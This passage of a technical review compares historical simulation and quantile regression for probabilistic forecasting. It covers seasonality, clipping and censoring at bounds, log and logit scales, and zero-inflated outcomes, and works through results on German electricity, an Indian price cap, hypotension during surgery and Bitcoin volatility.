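Another approach is to keep all the data and let the estimates depend on the date. The simplest version runs historical simulation separately for each season. With 364 errors and two equal seasons, each season has 182 errors, so its quantiles have 1.4 times the standard error that a full year would give. Avoiding the bias from pooling outweighs this loss of precision at the 95% level once the standard deviation in one season is about 14% larger than in the other, and at the 99% level once it is about 18% larger. Splitting the year into twelve months would leave about 30 errors in each, which is worthwhile at the 95% level only if the monthly standard deviations typically differ from their average by about 22%.

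Quantile regression can include the season as a predictor. If *d* is the day of the year, the general form is

$$\hat q_\tau = \big[a_\tau + \alpha_\tau(d)\big] + \big[b_\tau + \beta_\tau(d)\big]\, f$$

where α and β are smooth functions that have the same value at the end of the year as at the beginning. *Bivariate Gaussian models for wind vectors in a distributional regression framework* (2019) uses terms of this form in a related model. It describes them as necessary when the bias or the slope varies over the year, but possibly superfluous when the other predictors carry enough information.

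A sine and a cosine with a one-year period can describe a simple seasonal cycle. If both the intercept and the slope follow such a cycle, each quantile needs six coefficients instead of two. When the errors are the same all year, the variance of the fitted quantile is on average proportional to the number of coefficients. The seasonal regression would then need three years of data to be as precise as an ordinary line fitted to one year, and six years to be as precise as historical simulation using one year.

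Removing the seasonal cycle beforehand is less useful than it sounds. Lee and Scholtes recommend it because their theorem requires stationary data. But suppose someone with finished forecasts subtracts the seasonal average *s* from both the outcome and the forecast:

$$(y - s) - (f - s) = y - f$$

Subtracting the seasonal average from both the forecasts and the observations leaves the errors unchanged, so historical simulation gives the same results as before. Quantile regression may even get worse. If forecasts are 10 GW on calm days and 30 GW on volatile days, subtracting these averages makes every forecast zero. This removes the regression's only information about the season. Dividing by the seasonal average works better if the spread of the errors is proportional to the level. In this example, standard deviations of 1 GW on calm days and 3 GW on volatile days both become 0.1.

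More generally, the forecaster can remove the seasonal bias and then scale the errors as described earlier, with a predicted spread that depends on the date. This uses the data better than separate calibration because it estimates the shape of the distribution from both seasons together. With 364 normally distributed errors across two seasons, the 99% quantile has a standard error of 0.21 seasonal standard deviations, compared with 0.28 with separate calibration. The gain depends on the errors having the same shape of distribution in both seasons.

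The spread can be estimated from recent errors instead of the calendar, as in Cho and Matteson's GARCH correction. They tested it on electricity demand in New York, with Chronos as the forecasting model. Up to four steps ahead, the typical gap between local and nominal coverage was 5.7 percentage points with the correction, compared with 8.0 for the model's own intervals and 11.9 to 15.9 for the four conformal methods. From nine to 16 steps ahead, the gap was 7.6 points with the correction and 8.5 for the model's own intervals. Cho and Matteson explain that GARCH forecasts return fairly quickly to the average variance, which weakens the correction at longer horizons. A spread based on the calendar does not have this problem, because the date of the outcome is known at any horizon.

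## Truncation: quantities that cannot fall below zero or rise above a limit

A low quantile forecast of solar power can be negative before sunrise. Low quantile forecasts of any quantity with a lower limit can fall below that limit, because neither historical simulation nor quantile regression includes it in its formula. On the nine wind days, historical simulation adds −1.4 GW to the point forecast to get the 20% quantile, so a forecast of 1 GW gives −0.4 GW. Quantile regression's fitted 20% line, 0.9*f*, stays positive only because the errors in that sample shrink with the forecast. If the errors had been −2, 0 and +2 GW at every forecast level, the line would be *f* − 2, and a forecast of 1 GW would give −1 GW.

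Both methods can also produce quantiles above an upper limit. If the turbines can produce at most 35 GW, a forecast of 34 GW gives an 80% quantile of 35.4 GW with historical simulation and 37.4 GW with quantile regression.

### Bounded, censored, truncated and clipped

A bounded quantity has a lowest or highest possible value. Wind output, for example, can't be negative or exceed the capacity of the turbines. Censoring replaces every recorded value beyond a limit with the limit itself. A concert hall with 2,000 seats records 2,000 tickets sold, whether 2,000 or 5,000 people wanted one. In statistics, truncation means that cases beyond the limit are missing from the record.

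Clipping moves a quantile forecast that lies outside the possible range to the nearest bound, without changing the data. Energy papers often call this truncation too. Uniejewski and Ziel, for instance, "truncated" negative quantiles of demand, wind and solar power to zero.

Forecasters sometimes truncate their data on purpose. *Post-processing of ensemble photovoltaic power forecasts with distributional and quantile regression methods* (Mayer, Baran and colleagues, 2025) excludes daytime readings of exactly zero from seven Hungarian solar plants, because these indicate a malfunction or maintenance. *Sequential Methods for Error Correction of Probabilistic Wind Power Forecasts* (Jørgensen, Møller and colleagues, 2025) leaves out hours when Danish wind farms had probably cut their output because of grid congestion or negative prices. The resulting quantiles describe plants that are working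 and free to produce. Someone who needs the overall risk of low output has to add outages and curtailment separately.

Deleting ordinary zeros does more harm. Suppose the forecast is 2 GW and the outcome is normal with a mean and standard deviation of 2 GW, except that negative values become zero. Output is then zero on 16% of days, and the 20% quantile is 0.32 GW. Deleting the zeros raises the 20% quantile to 1.10 GW, but output falls below that on 33% of days.

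Censoring and truncating a distribution at zero have different effects. A normal distribution with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2 has 31% of its probability below zero. Censoring moves that 31% to exactly zero and leaves the median at 1. Truncation removes it and scales up the rest, so the median rises to 1.79 and an outcome of exactly zero has zero probability. Kocsis and Baran (2026) use a truncated normal distribution for wind speed in *AI and physics-based weather forecasting*. Mayer and colleagues use a normal distribution censored at zero and full capacity for solar power, which can reach both limits.

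### Clipping never raises the pinball loss

Let the possible range run from 0 to *C*. If a quantile forecast *q* is outside the range, replacing it with the nearest bound reduces the pinball loss by a fixed amount, whatever the outcome *y*:

$$q < 0 \le y: \quad L_\tau(q,y) - L_\tau(0,y) = \tau(y-q) - \tau y = -\tau q > 0$$

$$q > C \ge y: \quad L_\tau(q,y) - L_\tau(C,y) = (1-\tau)(q-y) - (1-\tau)(C-y) = (1-\tau)(q-C) > 0$$

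Clipping the 20% quantile from −0.4 GW to zero lowers its pinball loss by 0.08 GW. Clipping can't raise the pinball loss at any quantile level, so it can't raise a CRPS calculated from those losses either. It also keeps the quantiles in order, and any outcome inside an interval stays inside if outcomes on the edge count as inside.

The gain is often small, however, because low quantiles have a low τ. It was small in the Frankfurt rainfall test, for example.

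Clipping can also hide a badly fitted model. When Jørgensen and colleagues fitted their quantile regression to only 192 hours and those hours were calm, a sudden rise in wind led to forecasts 10 or even 100 times the actual output. Clipping would have turned the worst of these into forecasts of full capacity, which look plausible but are still far too high. Jørgensen and colleagues instead used a 5,000-hour window so that it would include both calm and windy periods.

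### Errors near the bound distort forecasts far from it

Wu, Leisen and Rubio (2025), in *Conformalized Regression for Continuous Bounded Outcomes*, point out that uneven spread is unavoidable when a quantity is bounded. If an outcome is between 0 and 1, its square can't exceed the outcome. With a mean of μ, the variance is therefore at most μ − μ², which shrinks to zero as the mean approaches 0 or 1. For a fleet with a capacity of 35 GW, the standard deviation can be as high as 17.5 GW when the mean outcome is 17.5 GW, but no higher than 1.9 GW when the mean is 0.1 GW. The errors therefore can't have the same distribution at every forecast, although historical simulation assumes they do.

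The next example shows where the damage appears. Suppose the outcome in GW is

$$y = \max(0,\; f + 2Z)$$

where *Z* is standard normal. Half the days have a forecast of 1 GW and half have a forecast of 10 GW. At 10 GW the bound hardly matters. At 1 GW, the outcome is zero on 31% of days, and the error can't be lower than −1 GW.

Errors below −1 GW can therefore come only from the 10 GW days, which are half of the sample. The pooled 5% quantile is the value *x* for which ½Φ(*x*/2) = 0.05, which is −2.56 GW. With plenty of data, historical simulation gives these quantiles at a forecast of 10 GW:

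| Quantile level | Historical simulation (GW) | True quantile (GW) | Share of outcomes below the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.89 | 5.35 | 2% |
| 5% | 7.44 | 6.71 | 10% |
| 20% | 9.00 | 8.32 | 31% |
| 50% | 10.00 | 10.00 | 50% |
| 95% | 13.29 | 13.29 | 95% |

At a forecast of 1 GW, clipping raises the 5% quantile forecast from −1.56 GW to 0 GW. The clipped value is correct, and so are the clipped quantiles at every other level. The quantile forecasts are inaccurate only at 10 GW, where clipping has no effect. An operator who relied on the 5% quantile there would be short on 10% of days, twice as often as intended. The average miss rate is still 5%, because there are no misses on the 1 GW days.

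### A straight line cannot follow the kink

Quantile regression gets both forecast levels right in this example, because a line can pass through any two points. The trouble comes between them. The true 5% quantile is

$$q_{0.05}(f) = \max(0,\; f - 3.29)$$

which is flat up to a forecast of 3.29 GW and then rises with a slope of 1. The line through the true quantiles at 1 and 10 GW gives 2.98 GW for a new forecast of 5 GW. The correct value is 1.71 GW, and the outcome would fall below the line's value about 16% of the time.

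Adding days with a forecast of 5 GW to the sample helps only partly, since the three true quantiles don't lie on a line. If the three forecasts are equally common, the 5% quantile forecasts are:

| Point forecast (GW) | True 5% quantile (GW) | Historical simulation, clipped (GW) | Quantile regression (GW) | Outcomes below: historical simulation, quantile regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0%, 0% |
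| 5 | 1.71 | 2.12 | 2.62 | 7.5%, 12% |
| 10 | 6.71 | 7.12 | 5.90 | 7.5%, 2% |

Here clipped historical simulation is closer to the truth than the fitted line at both higher forecasts. The example favours historical simulation because, apart from the bound, the errors have the same distribution at every forecast. But it also shows that a fitted slope can make quantile forecasts less accurate when the slope is mainly caused by a limit. Clipping doesn't help the line, because none of its three values is negative.

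### Censored quantile regression

A better approach is to include the clipping in the fit. Censored quantile regression, which the economist James Powell proposed in the 1980s, replaces the line with the larger of zero and a line:

$$(a_\tau, b_\tau) = \arg\min_{a,\,b} \sum_{i=1}^{n} L_\tau\big(\max(0,\; a + b f_i),\; y_i\big)$$

*Quantile Regression under Limited Dependent Variable* (Alejo and Montes-Rojas, 2021) gives the version for a lower and an upper limit, which clips the line at both. The method works because clipping never reverses the order of two values, so if *a* + *bf* is the τ-quantile of an unbounded variable, the clipped line is the τ-quantile of the clipped variable.

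The unbounded variable can be real, like demand for concert tickets, or just a mathematical convenience, like negative wind power. A promoter planning a bigger hall needs quantiles of the unbounded demand, so the line should not be clipped, while a grid operator forecasting wind power needs the clipped quantiles.

In the example with three forecast levels, the method finds *f* − 3.29 and gives the correct quantile at all three. The 1 GW days no longer affect the slope, because every line that is at or below zero at 1 GW gives those days the same loss. For the same reason, the archive must contain at least two different forecasts at which the quantile is above zero. With forecasts of only 1 and 10 GW, many lines fit equally well, and the 5% quantile at 5 GW could be anything from 0 to 2.98 GW.

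Powell's *Censored regression quantiles* (1986) extended the method from the median to other quantiles. Powell (1986) explains in *Two-Step Quantile Estimation of the Censored Regression Model* that the form of the clipped quantiles does not depend on the error distribution. The Tobit model, the usual regression for censored data, instead assumes normal errors with constant spread.

Alejo and Montes-Rojas used a simulation to show what happens when quantile regression ignores the limits. They generated 4,000 outcomes, replacing any below 0 with 0 and any above 1 with 1. In half of the data the spread was constant, and in the other half it grew with the predictor. At the 20% level, the true slopes in the two halves were 1 and 0.72. Ordinary quantile regression on the pooled data estimated 0.56, which is too low for either half, while the censored version estimated 0.82. At the 80% level, the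 true slopes were 1 and 1.28, and the ordinary estimate was 0.72. Both methods correctly estimated a median slope of 1.00 because the median stayed within the limits throughout.

#### Finding the best clipped line

The clipped line is harder to fit. *Learning non-smooth models* (2018) notes that the total loss is neither smooth nor convex, so a search that only moves downhill can stop at a line that doesn't minimize it. For example, if the search starts from a line that is negative on every day, all the quantile forecasts are zero, and small changes to the line don't alter the loss. The paper solves the problem exactly by adding a yes-or-no variable for whether the line is above zero at each observation. Alejo and Montes-Rojas smooth the loss instead.

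With the point forecast as the only predictor, a computer can also try every line through two data points, as in ordinary quantile regression.

*Quantile Regression with Censoring and Endogeneity* (2011) describes a simpler approximation, which for a lower limit of zero has these steps:

1. Estimate the chance of a zero outcome at each forecast.
2. Keep the days on which that chance is below τ, since the τ-quantile is above zero only on those days.
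3. Fit an ordinary quantile regression to them.
4. Keep the days on which the new line is above zero, and repeat.

At the 5% level, this drops the 1 GW days, which have a 31% chance of zero, and keeps the 5 GW days, which have a 0.6% chance. The line through the quantiles at 5 and 10 GW is then *f* − 3.29. The selection must depend on the forecast, not the outcome, so any zeros on the selected days stay in the sample. Removing them would truncate the data.

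The same correction works for historical simulation, which amounts to fixing *b* at 1. In the example with two forecast levels, the first offset of −2.56 GW gives a negative quantile at 1 GW, so the forecaster drops the 1 GW days and recalculates the quantile from the 10 GW days. The new offset of −3.29 GW is correct at both levels and at every forecast between them.

The R package quantreg includes Powell's estimator for fixed limits and two methods for limits that vary at random, as Koenker reports in *Censored Quantile Regression Redux*. Powell's estimators can still be biased when the archive is short. Khan and Powell, in *Two-step estimation of semiparametric censored regression models*, cite simulations that show this bias in small samples, and they propose two-step versions to address it.

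Isotonic regression, which assumes only that higher forecasts mean higher outcomes, can follow the kink without special treatment. It also never forecasts a value outside the range of past outcomes, so it needs no clipping. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) uses a quantile version to correct forecasts of the time until an event. The record covers only 18 hours, so events that have not happened by then get a dummy value of 1,000 hours. For forecasts above about 16 hours, the corrected 75% quantile jumps to the dummy value, which means only that the quantile is beyond 18 hours.

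### Log and logit scales

Another remedy is to forecast on a scale without limits and convert the result back. This works for quantiles because an increasing transformation *h* leaves probabilities unchanged:

$$P(y \le q) = P\big(h(y) \le h(q)\big)$$

Converting the τ-quantile of *h*(*y*) back therefore gives the τ-quantile of *y*. Means don't have this property. Outcomes of 1 and 100 have a mean of 50.5, but averaging their logarithms and converting back gives 10.

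The logarithm suits a quantity that must be positive. An error on the log scale is log *y* − log *f*, the logarithm of the ratio *y*/*f*, so historical simulation on this scale multiplies the new forecast by a quantile of past ratios. On the nine wind days, the ratios are 0.9, 1 and 1.1, three times each, so historical simulation gives the same 20% to 80% intervals as quantile regression but doesn't have to fit a slope.

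For a quantity between 0 and *C*, the usual choice is the logit, log[*y*/(*C* − *y*)]. Historical simulation then multiplies the odds *f*/(*C* − *f*) by a quantile of past odds ratios. Suppose the capacity is 40 GW and the 10% and 90% quantiles of the past odds ratios are 0.5 and 2:

| Point forecast (GW) | Odds | 10% quantile (GW) | 90% quantile (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1/9 | 2.1 | 7.3 |
| 20 | 1 | 13.3 | 26.7 |
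| 36 | 9 | 32.7 | 37.9 |

The intervals narrow as the forecast approaches either limit, and they extend further towards the middle of the range than towards the nearer limit. This is plausible for wind power, but it is an assumption. The transformation determines how fast the spread shrinks, and the spread in the data may shrink at a different rate.

Wu and colleagues fit a bounded distribution to each case and use it to determine the interval's shape. They find the probability it gave to outcomes at or below the actual one, and convert that probability into a score, the matching number of standard deviations on a normal curve. If the model is right, 90% of these scores lie within 1.64 of zero. If the conformal quantile of the absolute scores is 1.8 instead, the new interval runs from the 3.6% to the 96.4% quantile of the fitted distribution, so it can't leave the possible range. They prefer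 this to clipping symmetric intervals, which they say produces "uninformative intervals near the boundaries".

#### Exact zeros

The logarithm of zero does not exist, and neither does the logit at either limit. A common fix is to add a small constant first. Kocsis and Baran fit quantile regression to log(*y* + 0.01), with *y* the wind speed in metres per second. (Converted back, a very low quantile could still be slightly negative, but never below −0.01.)

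The constant can matter a great deal. In the example with forecasts of 1 and 10 GW, zeros on the 1 GW days make up 15% of the sample. Historical simulation on the log scale treats them as extremely large relative errors and applies them to the 10 GW days as well:

| Constant added (GW) | 5% quantile at 10 GW, historical simulation (GW) | 5% quantile at 5 GW, quantile regression (GW) |
|---|---|---|
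| 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 4.50 | 1.48 |
| True quantile | 6.71 | 1.71 |

The quantile regression here fits log(*y* + constant) as a linear function of the point forecast. Without the transformation, historical simulation gave 7.44 GW in the same situation and quantile regression 2.98 GW. A log scale is a good choice when errors are proportional to the forecast and zeros are rare, because with many zeros the arbitrary constant can determine the result.

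### Modelling the chance of zero separately

A two-part model avoids the constant. One part estimates *p*, the chance of a zero outcome, and the other estimates the distribution of the non-zero outcomes. The τ-quantile is zero if τ is at most *p*. Otherwise it is the quantile of the non-zero outcomes at the level

$$\frac{\tau - p}{1 - p}$$

In the earlier example with a forecast of 2 GW, *p* is 16%. The 20% quantile is therefore the 4.9% quantile of the non-zero outcomes, or 0.32 GW, which is correct. One difficulty is that an ordinary quantile can depend on an extreme quantile of the non-zero outcomes. The level of that extreme quantile also changes with the forecast, so the second part has to cover many levels.

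The chance of zero can come from a logistic regression, or from the share of zeros on days with similar forecasts. Alejo and Montes-Rojas explain that censored quantile regression also provides an estimate, which is the share of quantile levels at which the fitted line is below zero.

Li, Diaz-Rincon and colleagues (2026), in *Classification-Powered Conformal Inference for Zero-inflated Outcomes*, combine a classifier with conformal prediction. Their example is the amount by which carbon monoxide exceeds a safe level, which is zero most of the time if the air is clean. When the classifier predicts zero, the forecast is exactly zero. Otherwise the method gives an interval, and it sets the coverage of these intervals so that the overall rate is right. If *r* is the share of cases with a predicted zero, β the share of those predictions that are correct, and *c* the overall target, the intervals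 need a coverage of

$$\frac{c - r\beta}{1 - r}$$

With a 90% target, if zeros are predicted half the time and 98% of those predictions are correct, the intervals used the other half of the time need to contain only 82% of outcomes. They can therefore be shorter than ordinary conformal intervals, which don't account for how predictable the zeros are. This is a drawback for someone who cares most about polluted days. The guarantee is unconditional, meaning that it holds on average over all days, so correct zero predictions make up for more frequent misses when the air may be unsafe.

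### Electricity prices at a cap

*Cap-Aware Boosting for Green Day-Ahead Electricity Price Forecasting* (Pratap, 2026) studies an Indian market for renewable power where prices are capped at 10,000 rupees per MWh. From January to mid-September 2026, 6,398 of the 24,672 quarter-hour prices, or 26%, were within 10 rupees of the cap. The point forecast combines a classifier, which estimates the chance of a capped price, with a model of the logarithm of the price.

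The system makes its quantile forecasts without the classifier, using separate models to predict nine quantiles of the log price. It converts these back to rupees, adds the matching quantile of each model's errors over the last 30 days, sorts the results and clips them to the range from zero to the cap. Adding the error quantiles is historical simulation applied to quantile forecasts.

The 80% intervals contained 81% of all prices but only 64% of the 464 prices below 1,000 rupees. Selecting prices by their outcome, as in the British test, may explain part of that shortfall. The overall 81% does not rule out intervals that are too narrow for some prices, because with this many prices at the cap, a perfect forecast would cover more than 80%. If a price has a 30% chance of being at the cap, for example, the correct 90% quantile is the cap itself. No price can be above it, so the correct interval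 contains 90% of outcomes instead of 80%.

A later version of Pratap's system separates the two tasks more fully by training the price model only on prices below the cap. On ten days in November 2026, its mean absolute error was 607 rupees, compared with 708 for a version trained on all prices. The later version also had new inputs and gave more weight to recent data, so the separation may explain only part of the improvement.

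The limit can also change. The training data contained prices of up to 12,000 rupees, so a fixed threshold of 9,990 did not always identify capped prices correctly. Similarly, the upper limit on wind and solar output rises as fleets grow. Forecasters can adjust for this by dividing each forecast and outcome by the capacity at the time.

### Low blood pressure during surgery

*Forecasting cumulative intraoperative hypotension burden* (Zhao, 2026) directly tests historical simulation on a medical quantity with many zeros. Zhao predicts how far and for how long a patient's blood pressure will fall below 65 mmHg in the next 15 minutes of an operation. Five minutes at 60 mmHg count as 25 mmHg·min, and the total is zero if the pressure never falls below 65 mmHg. The total was zero in about two thirds of the 15,575 test cases.

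The baseline assumes that the latest pressure will last for 15 minutes, adds a quantile of past errors, and clips the result at zero. This is historical simulation. The other models are boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees and here minimise the pinball loss:

| Method | Pinball loss at the 90% level (mmHg·min) |
|---|---|
| Same quantile for every patient | 4.458 |
| Historical simulation | 2.900 |
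| Boosted trees, latest pressure only | 2.538 |
| Boosted trees predicting the error, 30 minutes of history | 2.256 |
| Boosted trees predicting the outcome, 30 minutes of history | 2.196 |

Historical simulation had good unconditional coverage, with 90.6% of outcomes below its 90% quantile forecast, but its loss was 14% higher than that of the trees that used only the latest pressure and 32% higher than that of the best model in the table.

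Part of the reason is that the point forecast is already clipped at zero. A patient at 66 mmHg and one at 100 mmHg both have a point forecast of zero, so historical simulation gives them the same 90% quantile, although the first is much closer to danger. A straight-line quantile regression on that point forecast would have the same fault. The trees use the pressure itself as an input, so they can give the two patients different quantiles. When a forecasting system can supply its unclipped prediction, postprocessing should start from that and apply the limit at the end.

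## Head-to-head results on electricity and financial data

In the surgery test, the boosted trees had both a different method and better information, because they used blood pressure readings that the point forecast had clipped away. Many comparisons of historical simulation and quantile regression also vary the method and the information together. The clearest tests give both methods the same point forecasts and the same calibration window, and most come from European electricity markets.

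### German demand, wind and solar power

Uniejewski and Ziel applied both methods to the day-ahead forecasts of German demand, wind and solar power, using the 364-day windows described earlier. They scored the results from the end of 2015 to the end of 2023. Quantile regression had the lowest CRPS for every quantity, and its advantages over historical simulation and conformal prediction were all significant at the 1% level.

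On solar power the advantage was small, with a CRPS of 0.1301 for quantile regression and 0.1329 for historical simulation, a difference of 2%. Conformal prediction with absolute errors was much further behind on demand than on solar power:

| Quantity | Conformal prediction | Quantile regression | Reduction in CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | 0.7730 | 0.6103 | 21% |
| Solar power | 0.1331 | 0.1301 | 2% |
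| Wind power | 0.4296 | 0.4160 | 3% |
| Wind and solar power combined | 0.4755 | 0.4676 | 2% |
| Demand minus wind and solar power | 0.9071 | 0.7869 | 13% |

The 21% gain for demand may overstate quantile regression's advantage over historical simulation, because conformal prediction, unlike historical simulation, cannot correct a constant bias. If the errors were normal, a constant bias of about three quarters of a standard deviation would produce the whole 21%.

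Uniejewski and Ziel then used the quantiles as extra inputs to models that forecast the electricity price. Prices rise more and more steeply with residual load (demand minus wind and solar power), so uncertainty about residual load raises the average price. In their illustration, the price is 92 euros per MWh when residual load is exactly 30 GW, but averages 122 euros when residual load is uncertain and centred on 30 GW.

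The price test ran from the end of 2017 to the end of 2023. It compared a model with about 20 variables and one with over 200, and added 201 quantiles of residual load to each:

| Extra inputs | Root-mean-square error, smaller model (euros per MWh) | Root-mean-square error, larger model (euros per MWh) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.86 | 24.17 |
| Quantiles from historical simulation | 26.63 | 24.15 |
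| Quantiles from conformal prediction | 26.64 | 24.15 |
| Bent versions of the point forecast | 25.67 | 23.93 |
| Quantiles from quantile regression | 23.92 | 22.75 |

In the smaller model, historical simulation quantiles reduced the error by 1% and quantile regression quantiles reduced it by 11%. Uniejewski and Ziel attribute the difference to the quality of the quantile forecasts, but another explanation is possible. A historical simulation quantile is the residual load forecast plus an offset. The price model already includes the forecasts of demand, wind and solar power, so the quantile adds little except slow changes in the offset as the window moves. With quantile regression, the slope also changes over time, which gives the price model more information.

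The "bent" inputs support this explanation. Each is the larger of the point forecast and a fixed quantile of past point forecasts. They are not quantile forecasts and do not use past errors, yet they helped more than historical simulation did. The CRPS is therefore stronger evidence about the quality of the quantiles than the price errors are.

### German electricity prices with 25 point forecasts

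Lipiecki and Uniejewski ran their tests on German day-ahead electricity prices from 2020 to 2024. Every day they trained 25 copies of a small neural network on the previous 1,456 days, which gave 25 point forecasts for each hour. The postprocessing methods then used a calibration window of 364 days.

One version of quantile regression used the average of the 25 forecasts as its only predictor, and another used all 25 as separate predictors. Lipiecki and Uniejewski don't specify which point forecast historical simulation used. If it was the average, as seems likely, the comparison with the one-predictor version is a direct test of the two methods. The table gives average pinball losses, which are half the CRPS:

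| Method | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical simulation | 1.541 | 4.541 | 11.272 | 5.728 | 7.759 |
| Quantile regression, average forecast | 1.550 | 4.341 | 11.013 | 5.266 | 7.607 |
| Quantile regression, 25 forecasts | 1.633 | 4.705 | 11.763 | 5.396 | 7.782 |
| Same, with lasso | 1.521 | 4.219 | 11.003 | 5.103 | 7.492 |
| Same, with non-negative slopes | 1.521 | 4.225 | 11.014 | 5.134 | 7.482 |

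With one predictor, quantile regression beat historical simulation by 2% to 8% in every year except 2020. With 25 unrestricted predictors, it did worse than historical simulation in every year except 2023.

The one-predictor version had a larger advantage in the tails. Its pinball loss, averaged over the two ends of the interval, was 8% lower than that of historical simulation for 80% intervals and 15% lower for 98% intervals. Extreme quantiles are harder to estimate, so the spread of the errors must have varied enough with the forecast to outweigh the extra noise. With 25 predictors, the loss was 4% lower than that of historical simulation for 80% intervals but 9% higher for 98% intervals.

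#### Why 25 predictors overfit

The 25 networks have the same structure and differ only because of randomness in their training, so their forecasts are very similar. A regression can hardly separate their effects, but it can fit noise in the calibration sample by giving the forecasts large positive and negative slopes that nearly cancel out.

Suppose the lowest forecast is 80 euros and the highest is 81, and the regression gives them slopes of −5 and +6. The quantile forecast is then 6 × 81 − 5 × 80 = 86 euros. If the highest forecast rises to 84 euros the next day and the lowest stays at 80, the quantile forecast jumps to 104 euros.

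If the errors are independent and have the same distribution at every forecast, estimating *k* coefficients from *n* days raises the CRPS by a fraction of roughly *k*/*n*. With 364 days, that is 0.5% for the version with one predictor (two coefficients) and 7.1% for the version with 25 predictors (26 coefficients). The larger version should therefore do about 6.6% worse, and it actually did 2% to 8% worse.

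Lasso reduces overfitting by adding a penalty for large slopes to the pinball loss:

$$\min_{a,\,b} \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} L_\tau\Big(a + \sum_{j=1}^{25} b_j f_{ij},\; y_i\Big) + \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{25} |b_j|$$

Slopes of −5 and +6 add 11λ to the total, while slopes of 0 and 1 add only λ. The regression therefore keeps the large slopes only if they improve the fit enough to outweigh the penalty. The penalty also sets many slopes to exactly zero. Lipiecki and Uniejewski tried 20 values of λ for each quantile level and chose the best with a criterion that weighs the fit against the number of coefficients.

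Their own method, isotonic quantile regression averaging, has no penalty but requires every slope to be zero or positive, so raising a point forecast can never lower a quantile. Isotonic distributional regression makes the same kind of assumption, but here the quantiles remain linear in the forecasts. Large slopes can no longer cancel out, as in the combination of −5 and +6. The restriction is easy to impose in the linear programme because solvers usually represent each slope as a positive part minus a negative part, and the method leaves out the negative parts.

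Lasso kept 12% of the slopes on average and the non-negative version kept 14%, or three to four of the 25 forecasts per quantile. Both tended to keep the lowest forecasts for the low quantiles and the highest for the high quantiles. The intervals can therefore widen when the networks' forecasts are further apart, which isn't possible when the average is the only predictor. This may be why lasso beat the one-predictor version in all five years, although the average gain was only 1.5%.

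Producing one day's forecasts took about a millisecond with historical simulation, 10 seconds with the one-predictor regression, 20 seconds with non-negative slopes and 10 minutes with lasso.

In *Ranking probabilistic forecasting models with different loss functions*, Serafin and Uniejewski (2024) report that an earlier remedy required the slopes to be non-negative and add up to one. They also warn that lasso lowers the pinball loss but does not completely fix intervals that are too narrow.

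### Coverage and trading profits

Lipiecki and colleagues compared quantile regression with conformal prediction on German and Spanish electricity prices from mid-2019 to 2023. Both methods used the same average of four point forecasts and the same calibration windows, from 28 to 182 days. Quantile regression's CRPS was 1% to 5% lower in seven of eight comparisons (four periods in each country). Conformal prediction was 0.5% better in the remaining one, Spain in 2023. Using the four point forecasts as separate predictors was less accurate than averaging them first, so even a few similar predictors can be too many when the windows are short.

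Combining methods did better still. Lipiecki and colleagues averaged the distributions from quantile regression, conformal prediction and isotonic distributional regression, and this average had a CRPS 2% to 7% lower than quantile regression alone.

The evidence on coverage is less favourable to quantile regression. Maciejowska, Serafin and Uniejewski (2023), in *Probabilistic forecasting with a hybrid Factor-QRA approach*, gave historical simulation and one-predictor quantile regression the same average of six point forecasts and a 182-day window. Both produced intervals that were too narrow on average in all three of the markets tested. The next table shows how many of the 24 hours of the day passed a test that checks both the coverage and whether misses are independent from one day to the next:

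| Market and test period | Method | 50% intervals | 80% intervals | 98% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German day-ahead, 2017–2023 | Historical simulation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | Quantile regression | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| German intraday, 2017–2019 | Historical simulation | 9 | 1 | 7 |
| | Quantile regression | 17 | 2 | 1 |
| Polish day-ahead, 2017–2019 | Historical simulation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | Quantile regression | 6 | 4 | 4 |

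Quantile regression did better overall, but not for 98% intervals in the German intraday market. These intervals run from the 1% to the 99% quantile, so a 182-day window has on average fewer than two days beyond each end, which is very little data for estimating a slope.

Maciejowska and colleagues propose methods that use the disagreement between 673 point forecasts, all from the same model but with training windows of different lengths. Before fitting the quantiles, they subtract the mean of these forecasts from the price and divide by their standard deviation. For 98% intervals in the German day-ahead market, these methods passed at 19 of the 24 hours, while historical simulation and ordinary quantile regression failed at every hour.

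They also simulated a company that trades electricity with a battery. The company bids to buy in the hour with the lowest predicted price, paying no more than a high quantile forecast, and offers to sell in the hour with the highest predicted price, accepting no less than a low quantile forecast. No method earned the most per MWh in every market and period, but historical simulation performed very well in Germany from 2017 to 2022.

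A method with a worse CRPS can still do well in this kind of trading because only two quantile forecasts matter each day. Serafin and Uniejewski simulated a trader who chose among nine forecasting models every day based on their results over the previous 30 days. The trader earned more when choosing by the coverage of the two quantiles used for trading than when choosing by the average pinball loss over all hours and levels.

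### Bitcoin volatility on a log scale

Historical simulation did better in a study of Bitcoin. In *Probabilistic Forecasting Cryptocurrencies Volatility*, Dudek, Orzeszko and Fiszeder forecast Bitcoin's daily realised variance, a measure of volatility equal to the sum of squared five-minute returns. They used point forecasts from 12 models for 2019 to 2021 and tested on the 365 days of 2021. Each day's calibration sample contained all earlier forecasts, so it grew from about two years to three.

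Their "residual simulation" is historical simulation with a smooth curve fitted to the past errors. They applied it to each model separately and to the mean and median of the 12 forecasts. Quantile regression used all 12 forecasts as predictors, so the two methods did not start from the same information. Dudek and colleagues also tested quantile regression forests, which can follow curved relationships. All methods ran on both the original scale and a log scale:

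| Method | CRPS on the log scale (× 10⁻⁴) | CRPS on the original scale (× 10⁻⁴) |
|---|---|---|
| Historical simulation, ridge regression forecast | 9.45 | 9.88 |
| Historical simulation, mean of 12 forecasts | 9.57 | 9.83 |
| Quantile regression, 12 forecasts | 9.57 | 9.63 |
| Quantile regression forest, 12 forecasts | 9.76 | 9.81 |

Dudek and colleagues' results support a weaker claim than their conclusion that historical simulation, particularly with linear models on a log scale, "consistently outperforms more sophisticated alternatives". On the log scale, the best of 14 versions of historical simulation beat quantile regression by only 1.3%, and only seven of the 14 had a lower CRPS. With the mean of the 12 forecasts, the two methods tied. On the original scale, quantile regression was better than every version of historical simulation.

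The log scale helps historical simulation because volatility errors grow with the level of volatility, and intervals built on that scale widen with the forecast. On the original scale, about 3.5% of the method's quantile forecasts were negative, which is impossible for a variance.

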